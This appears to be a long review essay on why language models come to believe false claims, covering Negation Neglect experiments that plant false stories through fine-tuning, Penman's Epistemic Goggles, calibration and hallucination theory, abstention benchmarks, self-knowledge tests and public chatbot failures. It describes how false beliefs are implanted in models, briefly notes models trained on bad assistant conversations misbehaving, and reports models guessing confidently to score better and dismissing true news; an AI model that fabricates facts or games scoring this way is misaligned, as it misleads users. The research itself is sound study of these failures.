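In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) studied this failure with stronger warnings and stranger claims. In one of their six made-up stories, the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. In another, Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python programming textbook. The Sheeran documents included forum threads about whether he should have spent £4 million on a training facility. Several sentences before and after each document stated that the story was entirely false and that nobody should believe it.

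The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on each story. They then asked 50 questions per story and measured the belief rate, the share of answers that treated the claim as true. Some questions were directly about the claim, while others tested whether the model had only learned to repeat it.

| What the model received | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the claim | 2.5% |
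| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents with warnings and the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Training on documents that deny the claim within the sentence (two claims) | 0% and 7% |

The warnings lowered the belief rate by less than four percentage points. Adding more warnings immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim did not solve the problem. Stating the truth, for instance that the American sprinter Noah Lyles won the race, helped more, but it helped least with the more plausible stories.

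Changing the sentences themselves worked. Models trained on statements such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold" mostly learned that he did not win. The 7% came from a claim about an invented man, Brennan Holloway, who the documents said was not a dentist. In open conversation, the model denied that he was a dentist, but it tended to write "dentist" when asked to fill a gap in a sentence about him. Mayne and colleagues think that the many denials had linked his name with dentistry. When they stopped training the model to predict words related to dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%.

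Labels that called a claim fictional failed in the same way. Mayne and colleagues tested them on a smaller Qwen model, along with three other qualifications, including one that gave the claim a 3% chance of being true. The average belief rate rose from 12% before training to above 97% afterwards with every kind of label. A reader should interpret "fictional" and "3% likely to be true" differently, and should not believe the claim in either case. Training had nearly the same effect with both labels, as if the claim had not been labelled at all.

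The effect appeared in every model tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It can also extend from claims to behaviour. After training on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each with a warning not to respond like that, some models behaved badly themselves, but others did not.

### Reading a label and retaining it

The same warnings mostly worked when they were in the prompt but failed when they were in the training data. A warning in the prompt is still available when the model writes its answer, so the model can use it to interpret the rest of the prompt. After training, the model no longer has the document and must answer from its parameters, or weights, which the training changed.

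To predict a report of Sheeran's victory, a model has to assign high probability to words about Sheeran winning, which are just as frequent after a warning as without one. Training therefore strengthens the connection between Sheeran and the gold medal, and the connection is still strong when a later question about the Olympics comes without the warning. Ideally, the model would use the connection only where a warning is present, or would store the story together with the fact that it is false.

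Mayne and colleagues showed that a model can learn to predict these documents without believing them. They trained a model on documents with repeated warnings about a false claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. At the same time, they trained it on answers to 150 questions in which the original model had either denied the eruption or not mentioned it. The resulting model denied the eruption in conversation but predicted the documents just as well as a model trained without the answers, which believed the claim. Both had an average prediction loss of 1.12 on new documents, down from 2.00 before training. When the researchers removed the answers and continued training on the documents alone, the model's belief in the eruption rose quickly.

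They conclude that models have an inductive bias towards treating the claim as true. An inductive bias is a tendency to settle on one of several solutions that fit the training data equally well. They don't know where the bias comes from, so this describes the problem more than it explains it. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, suggests that a label might be too short compared with the document. That can't be the full explanation, because surrounding every relevant sentence with warnings did not help either.

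Slocum and colleagues found one way to train a model on a false story without making it believe the story. Each training conversation began with the story, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to pretend it was true. After training, the model did not believe the story when this opening was removed. They suggest that the model had learned to play a role and that its ordinary beliefs had not changed. It is also possible that the model had little need to store the story, because it could take it from the opening.

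Some evidence supports that second reading. In a short experiment outside their paper, Mayne and colleagues added a paragraph describing the claim to the user's message and did not train the model to predict that paragraph. This prevented the model from taking up the belief at all. Sutradhar and Roger trained models on documents that each came after a statement of the document's false fact, again without training the model to predict the statement. At the lowest of three training speeds, the model accepted the facts only when the statement was present. At the higher speeds, it began to believe them without it. So a model can learn to accept a claim only in a particular context, but this restriction is easy to break.

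Models also attribute a claim to its source more reliably when it is in the prompt than when they learned it in training. When Sutradhar and Roger's original model gave an answer based on a false fact in its prompt, it almost always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. Models that learn a false fact through training tend to present it as their own knowledge and invent supporting details. Few careful readers would finish a document full of these warnings convinced that Sheeran is an Olympic champion, though people can also keep partly believing a story they know is false.

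This contrast counts against the idea that a lack of emotion explains the error. The model that rejects the Sheeran story in a prompt has the same design as the one that accepts it after training. If one has no feelings, presumably the other has none, so their different answers need another explanation. Something like a lasting feeling of doubt might still make a model retain a warning. But Mayne and colleagues got models to retain a denial just by writing it into the sentence itself.

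### What happens to the line between real and invented

Training a model to believe one falsehood might also make it more likely to accept others. Sutradhar and Roger checked this with the "real or fictional" test described earlier. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents asserting a single false fact, and compared them with the original. They paired each fictional name with a real one of the same kind, such as Hogwarts with Eton College, or the invented mineral "orrenite" with olivine.

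The original model scored 0.992 out of 1 at separating real names from well-known fiction, and 0.938 on names the researchers invented. After they implanted a false fact, the average score for well-known fiction fell only to 0.925, but the score for invented names fell to 0.620.

In the test with invented names, the models scored lower because they became more likely to treat those names as real. The average probability they gave to an invented name being real rose from 0.008 to 0.343, while the probability for real names stayed at about 0.96. A model that has just read thousands of confidently written documents about something that never happened apparently becomes more likely to accept other unfamiliar things as real. Hogwarts is less affected, presumably because the model already has a lot of information about it.

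This experiment tested one small model with a forced choice between two words. An average of 0.343 also means that the models still leaned towards "fictional". *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reported a separate small experiment in which training on false facts made it harder for a probe to tell true statements from false ones, but so did training on mathematics problems. Some of the damage may therefore come from narrow training of any kind.

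### Why models do not think that Harry Potter is real

The original Qwen model gave famous fictional names an average probability of only 0.002 of being real, although models are trained on plenty of text in which Harry Potter goes to Hogwarts. If models disregarded labels in ordinary pretraining, they should treat Hogwarts as a real school, so ordinary pretraining must differ somehow from these experiments. Researchers have proposed several explanations, all still conjectures about pretraining, though some have more evidence than others.

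The most convincing explanation for why models don't believe in Hogwarts is that text on the internet describes Harry Potter as fiction in the same sentences that discuss it. Reviews discuss J. K. Rowling's novels, film pages list the actor who played Harry, and encyclopedias introduce Hogwarts as a fictional school. These sentences are closer to the direct denials that worked in Mayne and colleagues' experiments than to the warnings that failed. The team also trained models on an equal mixture of documents that asserted a claim and documents that denied it within the sentence. Belief in the more outlandish claims ended up close to zero. This shows that direct denials can outweigh assertions in fine-tuning, but these studies don't show that such denials are the reason models don't believe in Hogwarts.

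Another suggestion is that, to treat a new claim as fiction, a model needs a fictional world to put it in. A sentence about wizards and Hogwarts fits easily with what the model has learned about the Harry Potter books, while a sentence about Ed Sheeran and the Olympics fits with what it has learned about the real world. A member of Mayne's team saw something like this when training the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on documents about a huge earthquake that supposedly destroyed San Francisco in 2023. The model's reasoning often mentioned the earthquake but then classed it as fiction, for example as part of the 2015 disaster film *San Andreas*. This evidence is only anecdotal, and the researcher later suspected that the training had been too weak. Adding warnings to the documents did not seem to make the model class the earthquake as fiction more often.

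The variety of text may matter too. In pretraining, a false statement about an Olympic race appears among many true ones about the same race. A network that treated the false statement as true everywhere would predict the true ones badly, so it has to learn when each applies. Fine-tuning on thousands of documents about one claim removes most of the conflicting text. Slocum and colleagues mixed in web pages, and the models still treated the false claims as true. But a random web page about gardening would not contradict a claim about cakes or sprinters. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to spread many false stories thinly through a full pretraining run, along with ordinary text about the same subjects.

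Mayne and colleagues also think that models may not have seen enough documents in this odd format, a confident news story between emphatic denials, to learn how to treat it. Gao and colleagues found that a model can learn to use labels, in their case web addresses, that it sees through most of its training. But when Mayne's team tried a small version of this with warnings, the results were mixed or negative. They trained only adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Changing the size of the adapters made little difference, but they did not try training the whole network. The later stage that turns a model into an assistant might also help it separate fiction from fact, though this is a guess.

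These experiments labelled documents as fictional, but the documents read like news reports and forum posts. A novel has many other signs that it is fiction, such as its narrator and chapter titles, and a model might use those even if it neglects an explicit label. Training models on the Sheeran claim as part of an ordinary novel would test this.

There may already be a case of Negation Neglect outside the laboratory. When a journal retracts a scientific paper, it often leaves the text online with a notice at the top, much like the format that failed in these experiments. In some rough early tests, Mayne's team found models that repeated the conclusions of retracted papers when asked about the subject, but identified the papers as retracted when asked about them directly. The models could also have learned the conclusions from copies without the notice, or from news coverage of the original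 claims. Still, the finding suggests that the Hogwarts test offers only limited reassurance, because a model that correctly answers a direct question about whether something is real may use it as fact when asked about something else.

### Epistemic Goggles

Penman's Goggles are an attempt to train a model on fictional text so that it still treats the text as fiction afterwards. In ordinary fine-tuning, the computer calculates a gradient, which specifies how to change each weight to make the training text more likely. Goggles are small networks that take the gradient and the model's activations as input and adjust the gradient before the weights change. The documents don't need labels, because the Goggles alter what the model learns from them.

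Penman first had to train the Goggles, using about 40,000 documents on roughly 4,000 invented subjects. A "student" copy of the model learned from some of the documents through the Goggles. A "teacher" copy had the document in its prompt, with an explanation that it was fictional, and answered questions accordingly. Penman then adjusted the Goggles to reduce

L = KL(questions about the story) + KL(unrelated questions)

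where KL measures how far the student's probabilities for each next word are from the target. For questions about the story, the target was the teacher's answer. For unrelated questions, it was the original model's answer, so that the student would not start calling everything fictional. In effect, the method takes a distinction that the model can already make when reading and trains the Goggles to write it into the weights.

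Penman then tested the finished Goggles on documents they had never seen. Models trained with the Goggles identified the planted content as fictional about 91% of the time, compared with about 9% for models trained on documents with written warnings. The invented dentist was the hardest case, at 76% with the Goggles and 0% with warnings. For the Sheeran story, written warnings worked no better than no warnings. The models trained with the Goggles remembered the stories and could discuss them as fiction, as people do with Sherlock Holmes's address. Their scores on general tests stayed about the same, and they rarely treated true facts about related subjects as fictional.

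Penman also trained models to attribute the documents to a safety test by the research group Redwood Research. These models mentioned the test when a question was about whether the planted content was real, but never in response to neutral questions. This is encouraging, because a model that had only learned to add a disclaimer would probably have added it where it was irrelevant too.

Penman also got this result without editing the gradient, by training a model directly on the teacher's answers while it learned the documents. That model resisted the Sheeran claim 95% of the time and the dentist claim 100% of the time. This method requires new questions and teacher answers for every subject, whereas a finished set of Goggles can work on any document. Both methods succeed where labels fail because they show the model, during training, how someone who had understood the label would answer.

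The Goggles have so far worked only on one model with 8 billion parameters, and only with adapters. Each new model or kind of label needs its own set, which takes about 12 hours to train on 16 powerful chips. They also stop working if the model learns too slowly. More importantly, they do not help a model recognise fiction. Penman already knew which documents were invented and sent only those through the Goggles.

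## Tests of whether models know what they do not know

A model that has learned a false story in training cannot look up where the story came from. It can still be more confident in some answers than in others, and decline to answer when its confidence is low. If its confidence is reliably higher for true answers than for false ones, it can avoid many false statements this way.

### Calibration and discrimination

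The usual measure of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is expected calibration error. A researcher asks the model many questions, sorts the answers into groups by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that are right:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group *k*, and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of its answers, and 45 of those, or 75%, are right. It is 50% confident in the other 40, and 20 of those, or 50%, are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, so the model's confidence is off by nine percentage points on average. All of this error comes from overconfidence in the 90% group.

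A model can achieve a low error by attaching the same confidence to every answer, so a useful model also needs discrimination, which means giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. The AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a model whose confidence is no better than a coin toss at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 for a model that separates them perfectly.

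Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, collected AUROC values from other researchers' work and found that they mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of questions wrong. To cut its wrong answers from 25 to 5 per 100 questions, the model would also have to withhold 39 of its 75 right answers, or 52%. With an AUROC of 0.85 it would still lose about 28% of its right answers, and the loss would become negligible only at 0.95 or more. Few users would accept such a cautious assistant, and Yona and colleagues think this is why developers release models that guess.

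Earlier results on calibration are more encouraging. Yona and colleagues cite work going back to Kadavath and colleagues in 2022 as showing that researchers can get well-calibrated confidence out of language models. But the training that turns a predictor into an assistant can make calibration worse. OpenAI's 2023 results on multiple-choice questions showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated after it had learned to predict text, and less so after reinforcement learning, the stage in which it learns from rewards.

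Training a model to predict text favours calibration because overconfidence raises the average training penalty. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the one the model prefers is right 60% of the time in similar text. If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.9, its average penalty, −log *p*, is about 0.98. If it gives 0.6, the penalty falls to about 0.67, the lowest possible. Reinforcement learning replaces that penalty with a reward for good answers, and the reward need not depend on the model's confidence.

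### Why a calibrated predictor makes things up

A calibrated model can still invent facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but he was born in the autumn.

If a person's date of birth is missing from a language model's training data, the model's best prediction is to give each day of the year a probability of about 1 in 365. Those probabilities are calibrated, but when asked to write a sentence about the birthday, the model gives a single date, which is almost always wrong. It could write "I don't know" instead, but biographies and obituaries rarely contain those words, so a model that predicts such text well rarely produces them.

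Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing two tasks, writing true statements and judging whether a statement is true. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can serve as a judge in this test, by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. They prove that

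error rate as a writer ≥ 2 × (error rate as a judge) − |V| / |E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold. For birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V| / |E| is close to zero. δ is also small after ordinary prediction training. If the data contain no clue to someone's birthday, the model judges dates no better than a coin toss, with an error rate of 0.5. The formula then implies that nearly everything it writes about that birthday will be false.

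How often this happens depends on how many facts the training data leave out. Those can't be counted directly, but the number of facts that appear exactly once gives an estimate. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. Alan Turing worked out the statistics of this kind of estimate. Using it, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Two of them had already proved a version of this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The newer proof also covers models that are given questions, and training data that include "I don't know" as a response.

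The theorem assumes that every statement in the training data is true, so a model could invent birthdays even if it were trained only on accurate reference books. The Ed Sheeran story was a different failure, because the models had learned it from false documents. Removing all fiction and error from the training data would prevent that mistake but not the invented birthdays.

The result applies only to predictors before assistant training, and to facts that follow no pattern. Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because the network receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, got this right by spelling the word out before answering. Hallucinations are not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of answers and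 a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would predict text poorly.

### What tests reward

Assistant training could teach a model to stop guessing, but Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that it often doesn't because of how the field grades models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even an answer with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns more on average than abstaining. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure gets a higher score than an otherwise identical one that admits when it doesn't know.

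Now suppose a wrong answer loses three points. At 60% confidence, the average score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80%, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. In general, a penalty of t / (1 − t) means the model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*. A threshold of 75% gives the penalty of three points used here, although the paper misprints it as two. A threshold of 90% gives a penalty of nine.

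Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide might still have rated an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained made-up claims. They want existing tests to state a confidence threshold in the instructions and penalize wrong answers accordingly. They prefer this to creating another hallucination test, because developers would still care most about the main leaderboards.

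This explanation does not rely on emotion. Students have feelings, and they still guess when an exam does not penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues do note that people learn to express uncertainty outside school, where inventing someone's birthday soon leads to embarrassment. Someone who believes that emotion supplies the motive for honesty could cite this, since embarrassment is one of the penalties people face for errors. But the penalty in the calculation is only a number, and a training program can subtract three points whether or not anything feels embarrassed.

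The penalty can work only if the model can tell, at least roughly, which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and Yona and colleagues are less optimistic that it can. They think developers have reduced errors mostly by teaching models more facts, not by making them better at recognising what they don't know. They also cite evidence that longer reasoning often increases hallucination and makes models less likely to abstain. Spelling out a word helps a model count its letters, but reasoning cannot recover a birthday that was missing from its training data. The two explanations are compatible, because a model might be poor at recognising its errors and also have learned to ignore the signs of error that it does detect.

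### How often current models guess

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, designed a test that penalizes wrong answers. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software. One question requires the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. The models cannot search the web, and they are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

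The test produces a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, not how often its answers are wrong.

According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for a version of the test revised in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it must have got 22% wrong and abstained or been partly right on the other 10%. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it did not get fully right that it answered wrongly, was therefore 22 / 32, or about 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of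 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and fewer than 5% wrong, and abstained or was partly right on the rest.

Which model did better depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. With no penalty, Fable wins by 68 points to 59. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, Carbon leads by 54 to 46. With the three-point penalty from the earlier example, Fable scores 2 and Carbon about 45.

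The lowest hallucination rate on the results page was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra got more questions right than any model except the newer Claude Fable 5.2, but it still guessed on more than half of those it could not answer. Jackson and colleagues had found a year earlier that a model's hallucination rate did not depend on how many questions it got right. Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 answered 39% correctly and had a rate of 81%.

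These models guess at rates ranging from 4% to 69%. If a lack of feeling made guessing unavoidable, they should all guess at a high rate, since presumably either all of them feel something or none do. Rates can also change quickly within one company. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed at a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy rose slightly. The figures do not show how OpenAI reduced the guessing. The models might also differ in functional emotions.

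A low rate is not always a sign of self-knowledge, because a model that refused every question would score 0%. The rate also depends on the questions. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* gave Argon a rate of 15%, which Artificial Analysis had measured before it revised the test. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, replaced others, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. So the difference between GPT-6 Astra's 51% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% in November is not evidence that OpenAI's models became worse. Even on the same version of the test, each model's rate is calculated only from the questions it could not answer correctly, which were 32% of the questions for Fable and about 41% for Carbon.

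Carbon's results still provide good evidence that a model can choose when to abstain. Over 90% of its full answers were right. If it had skipped questions at random, it would have been able to answer over 90% of the skipped ones correctly too, but no model tested comes close to knowing 90% of the answers on the test. It must therefore have abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong.

They may also have lost fewer right answers for each wrong one avoided than the simulation by Yona and colleagues would suggest. If Carbon could have matched Fable's 68% by answering everything, it gave up about 9 right answers in every 100 questions to avoid about 27 wrong ones. The simulated model gave up 39 to avoid 20. This is only an illustration, because nobody has published Carbon's score when it has to answer every question. If it could have got 80% right, it gave up many more right answers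 and avoided fewer wrong ones.

Artificial Analysis has since added a penalty for guessing to its main ranking, much as Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version of its Intelligence Index in October, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for another 5%. Developers who want to rank higher now have a reason to teach their models to abstain, although most of the index still tests other skills.

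### Asking a model whether it knows

Abstaining is only indirect evidence of self-knowledge, because a model that is cautious about every question can abstain as often as one that can tell which answers it knows. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used a method from psychology to distinguish the two. They asked models trivia questions, such as which city the actor David Soul comes from. They asked in a separate conversation whether the model knew the answer, which prevented it from simply defending an answer it had just given.

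They then compared two proportions. The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions that the model said it could answer. The false alarm rate is the share of wrongly answered questions that it also said it could answer. The measure of self-knowledge is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A score of 0 means that the model's claims to know are worthless, 1 is moderate, and 2.5 or more is nearly perfect. A model that always says "yes" gains nothing, because its false alarms rise along with its hits. The rates in the table follow from the accuracy and failure figures that Park and colleagues report.

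| Model | Said it knew, when right | Said it knew, when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B after training | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest simple match rate, with its "yes" or "no" on whether it knew the answer matching the outcome 91% of the time. This was mostly because it got 93% of the questions right and answered "yes" nearly every time. On the questions it went on to get wrong, it still answered "yes" 88% of the time. The three commercial models in the table are from late 2025 and no longer the latest, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

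The last row shows what training can add. Park and colleagues made many copies of the small Qwen model, each with slightly different random changes to its weights. They tested every copy on pairs of questions, moved the original's weights towards those of the copies that did best, and repeated the process. A copy earned two points if it answered correctly and said that it knew the answer. It earned one point if it answered correctly but said that it did not know, or if it answered wrongly and admitted not knowing. It earned nothing if it answered wrongly and claimed to know. If only accurate self-reports had earned points, a model could have got full marks by answering every question wrongly and saying that it did not know.

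Five small models from three families improved in this way, reaching scores between 0.89 and 1.02. The gains carried over to other sets of questions and to languages other than English. A few simple rewards brought a model with 3 billion parameters to about the same level of self-knowledge as much larger commercial models, though its knowledge was still far behind theirs. The training gave it nothing like a feeling of doubt, unless rewards for the right reports can produce one. A d′ of 1 still leaves many mistakes, and after training the model reported knowing the answer to nearly a third of the questions it got wrong.

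### Self-knowledge or good guesses about the question

A model could do well on this test without examining itself, by claiming ignorance whenever a name looks obscure, since questions about minor actors are harder than questions about capital cities. Park and colleagues tried to rule this out by first teaching a model some invented facts, then giving it the self-knowledge training on real trivia only. The model also became better at telling which of the invented facts it had learned. General experience of which subjects are obscure would not have helped, since these facts existed nowhere else. But the model could still have recognized the facts it had learned because their names were more familiar after training.

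*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets a stricter standard for introspection. A model's report must depend on something inside the model that nobody could work out from the input alone. The model must also represent its own state as a state, as in "I produced this answer by guessing". The paper compares such a model to a program that can obtain a description of the values in its memory, whereas an ordinary program only uses them.

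Singh and colleagues then re-examined earlier experiments that seemed to show introspection. In one, the experimenters had sorted sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, and the model learned from examples to predict the group of a new sentence. But many of the groupings also matched differences in meaning, such as whether a person had done something wrong. When they used a grouping unrelated to meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the larger group.

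Another experiment examined conflicts between what a model has learned and what it has just read. For example, a model may have learned that the capital of France is Paris and then meet a prompt that says it is Rome. The experimenters measured how strongly each answer figured in the model's activations, sorted the strengths into three classes, and asked the model to predict the class. A model that could do this well would have some access to the competition between the true and false answers in its activations. Google's Gemma 3 27B was right about the strength of the true answer 48% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. But a simple classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome", in the form in which they enter the network, was right 57% of the time. The model's success therefore does not prove that it had access to its own activations.

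Some evidence is harder to explain by the input. In a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude models, an experimenter added the pattern for a concept directly to the models' activations, and they sometimes reported that someone had interfered with them, although nothing in the text revealed the change. Singh and colleagues ran a similar experiment on four open models and added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported interference in that case too, even when the instructions explained the difference between the two conditions. They could apparently tell that something was unusual, but not what had caused it.

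Singh and colleagues also discuss a 2024 experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which a trained model predicted its own behaviour better than another model that had the same information about it. This suggests that the first model used something the other model lacked. It might have run through its likely answer in advance, which requires no separate representation of its own state. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence so far does not establish introspection in the strong sense. This is a weaker claim than saying that models lack metacognition altogether.

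Whether a model inspects itself or has a good sense of which questions are hard matters less to a user who wants reliable answers than it does to a theory of mind. Either way, a warning is useful if it appears on the wrong answers. People rely on such cues too. Singh and colleagues cite psychology research that found that people's judgments of how well they will remember something can depend on how familiar it seems, rather than on access to the memory itself. If human feelings of knowing partly work like this, evidence that a model uses familiarity does not by itself show that it is worse than people at knowing what it knows.

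### Confidence in a falsehood

Yona and colleagues propose a less demanding standard for models than knowing when they are wrong. They think a model should at least report how likely it is to repeat its answer. "I'm confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not sure" that it might well give a different one. They would also stop counting an error as a hallucination if the model had properly marked it as uncertain. An assistant with a search engine needs the same ability in order to decide whether to rely on its memory or look something up.

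A program that asked for the birthday several times and compared the answers would have detected that DeepSeek-V3 was guessing. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, although it stated each one without hedging.

Having models report their confidence would do little for the ones that had learned that Ed Sheeran won an Olympic sprint, because they would accurately report high confidence in the false claim. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think that only better knowledge can remove them. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained models to confess to misbehavior. The models learned to report deliberate violations of safety rules, but not hallucinations. Yona and colleagues' explanation is that a model cannot confess to an error that it does not represent as one.

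## Failures and successes in systems that people use

The models had no access to the web in the tests of self-knowledge. Many assistants that people use can search it, which lets them fill gaps in what they learned in training. Searching also creates new ways to fail, because an assistant has to decide when to search, which pages to rely on, and what to do when a page contradicts its training.

### Satire and an invented disease

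In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results for everyone in the United States. Users soon found absurd ones. According to Fortune (2024), one summary said, "Eating the right rocks can be good for you because they contain minerals". It apparently drew on an article in the Onion, a satirical newspaper. Another recommended mixing an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce.

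According to Google's blog post *AI Overviews*, hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and few serious pages discussed the question, a gap known as a data void. A geological software company had republished the satire on its website, and the summary linked to that page, one of the few on the subject. The advice about glue came from a discussion forum.

The system lacked information about the source. Readers of the Onion know that its articles are jokes, but the rock article lost that context when it appeared on a geology site. A system that knew rocks are not food could use that knowledge to reject the advice without being amused. A person would probably laugh at the advice, and the laughter might serve as a warning, but they would need the same knowledge to find it funny. Google responded by limiting satire, humour and forum posts in the summaries and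 improving its detection of nonsensical questions.

A year later Google's assistant Gemini made a similar mistake. Radio France asked it in June 2025 whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and Gemini quoted a comedy segment, including a lewd joke, as evidence that he had. The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Gemini gave the segment's title, "Charline Explodes the Facts", but did not use this clue about the source.

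In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team published blog posts and two preprints, papers that no reviewer has checked, about "bixonimania", an eyelid condition they had invented and attributed to blue light from screens. In an interview with Scientific American, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she described the clues she had left: the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the funders included the Sideshow Bob Foundation, and the methods section stated that the entire paper was made up.

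Chatbots described the disease as real anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", while Gemini said blue light caused it. Some questions named the disease, but when Osmanovic Thunström only described symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and raised bixonimania only after ruling out the alternatives.

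Copilot appears to have answered before the preprints containing the jokes came out. The Greek newspaper To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026) dates Copilot's answer to 13 April, and Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* dates the first preprint to 26 April. If both dates are right, Copilot was probably relying on the blog posts. These were only weeks old, so it had more likely found them by searching than learned them in training. Later answers may have drawn on the preprints through search or training, and models tend to lose warnings of this kind in training.

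The chatbots again lacked information about sources, in particular that nobody independent had ever described the disease. A feeling probably would not have supplied this, because human researchers made the same mistake. A paper in the medical journal Cureus cited bixonimania as a real condition, and the journal later retracted the paper. The researchers presumably had normal emotions but had not read the preprint, so nothing in it could have made them suspicious.

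In spring 2026, Straight Arrow News asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about sore eyes and dark circles. None of them suggested bixonimania, and when asked about it directly, all three said it was not real. The press had already exposed the hoax by then, so these answers are weak evidence that the chatbots would recognise a new one.

### True news rejected as false

On 3 January 2026 the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. in New York, the magazine WIRED asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why this had happened. It also asked Perplexity, an assistant built around web search. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. The AI critic Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT then attributed the user's "confusion"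 to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also got the news wrong, but Claude and Gemini did not.

To a model, a true report of a surprising event after its training cutoff looks much like an invented one. To tell them apart, the model needs the current date, has to infer that its training data are out of date, and has to search. Republic World (2026) reported two days later that ChatGPT, when asked whether the capture was legal, answered that Donald Trump was not the sitting US president, although he had been in office for almost a year. ChatGPT seems either to have lacked the current date or to have failed to infer that its data were old. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) points out that chatbots can in theory handle questions about current events but may not be optimised for them.

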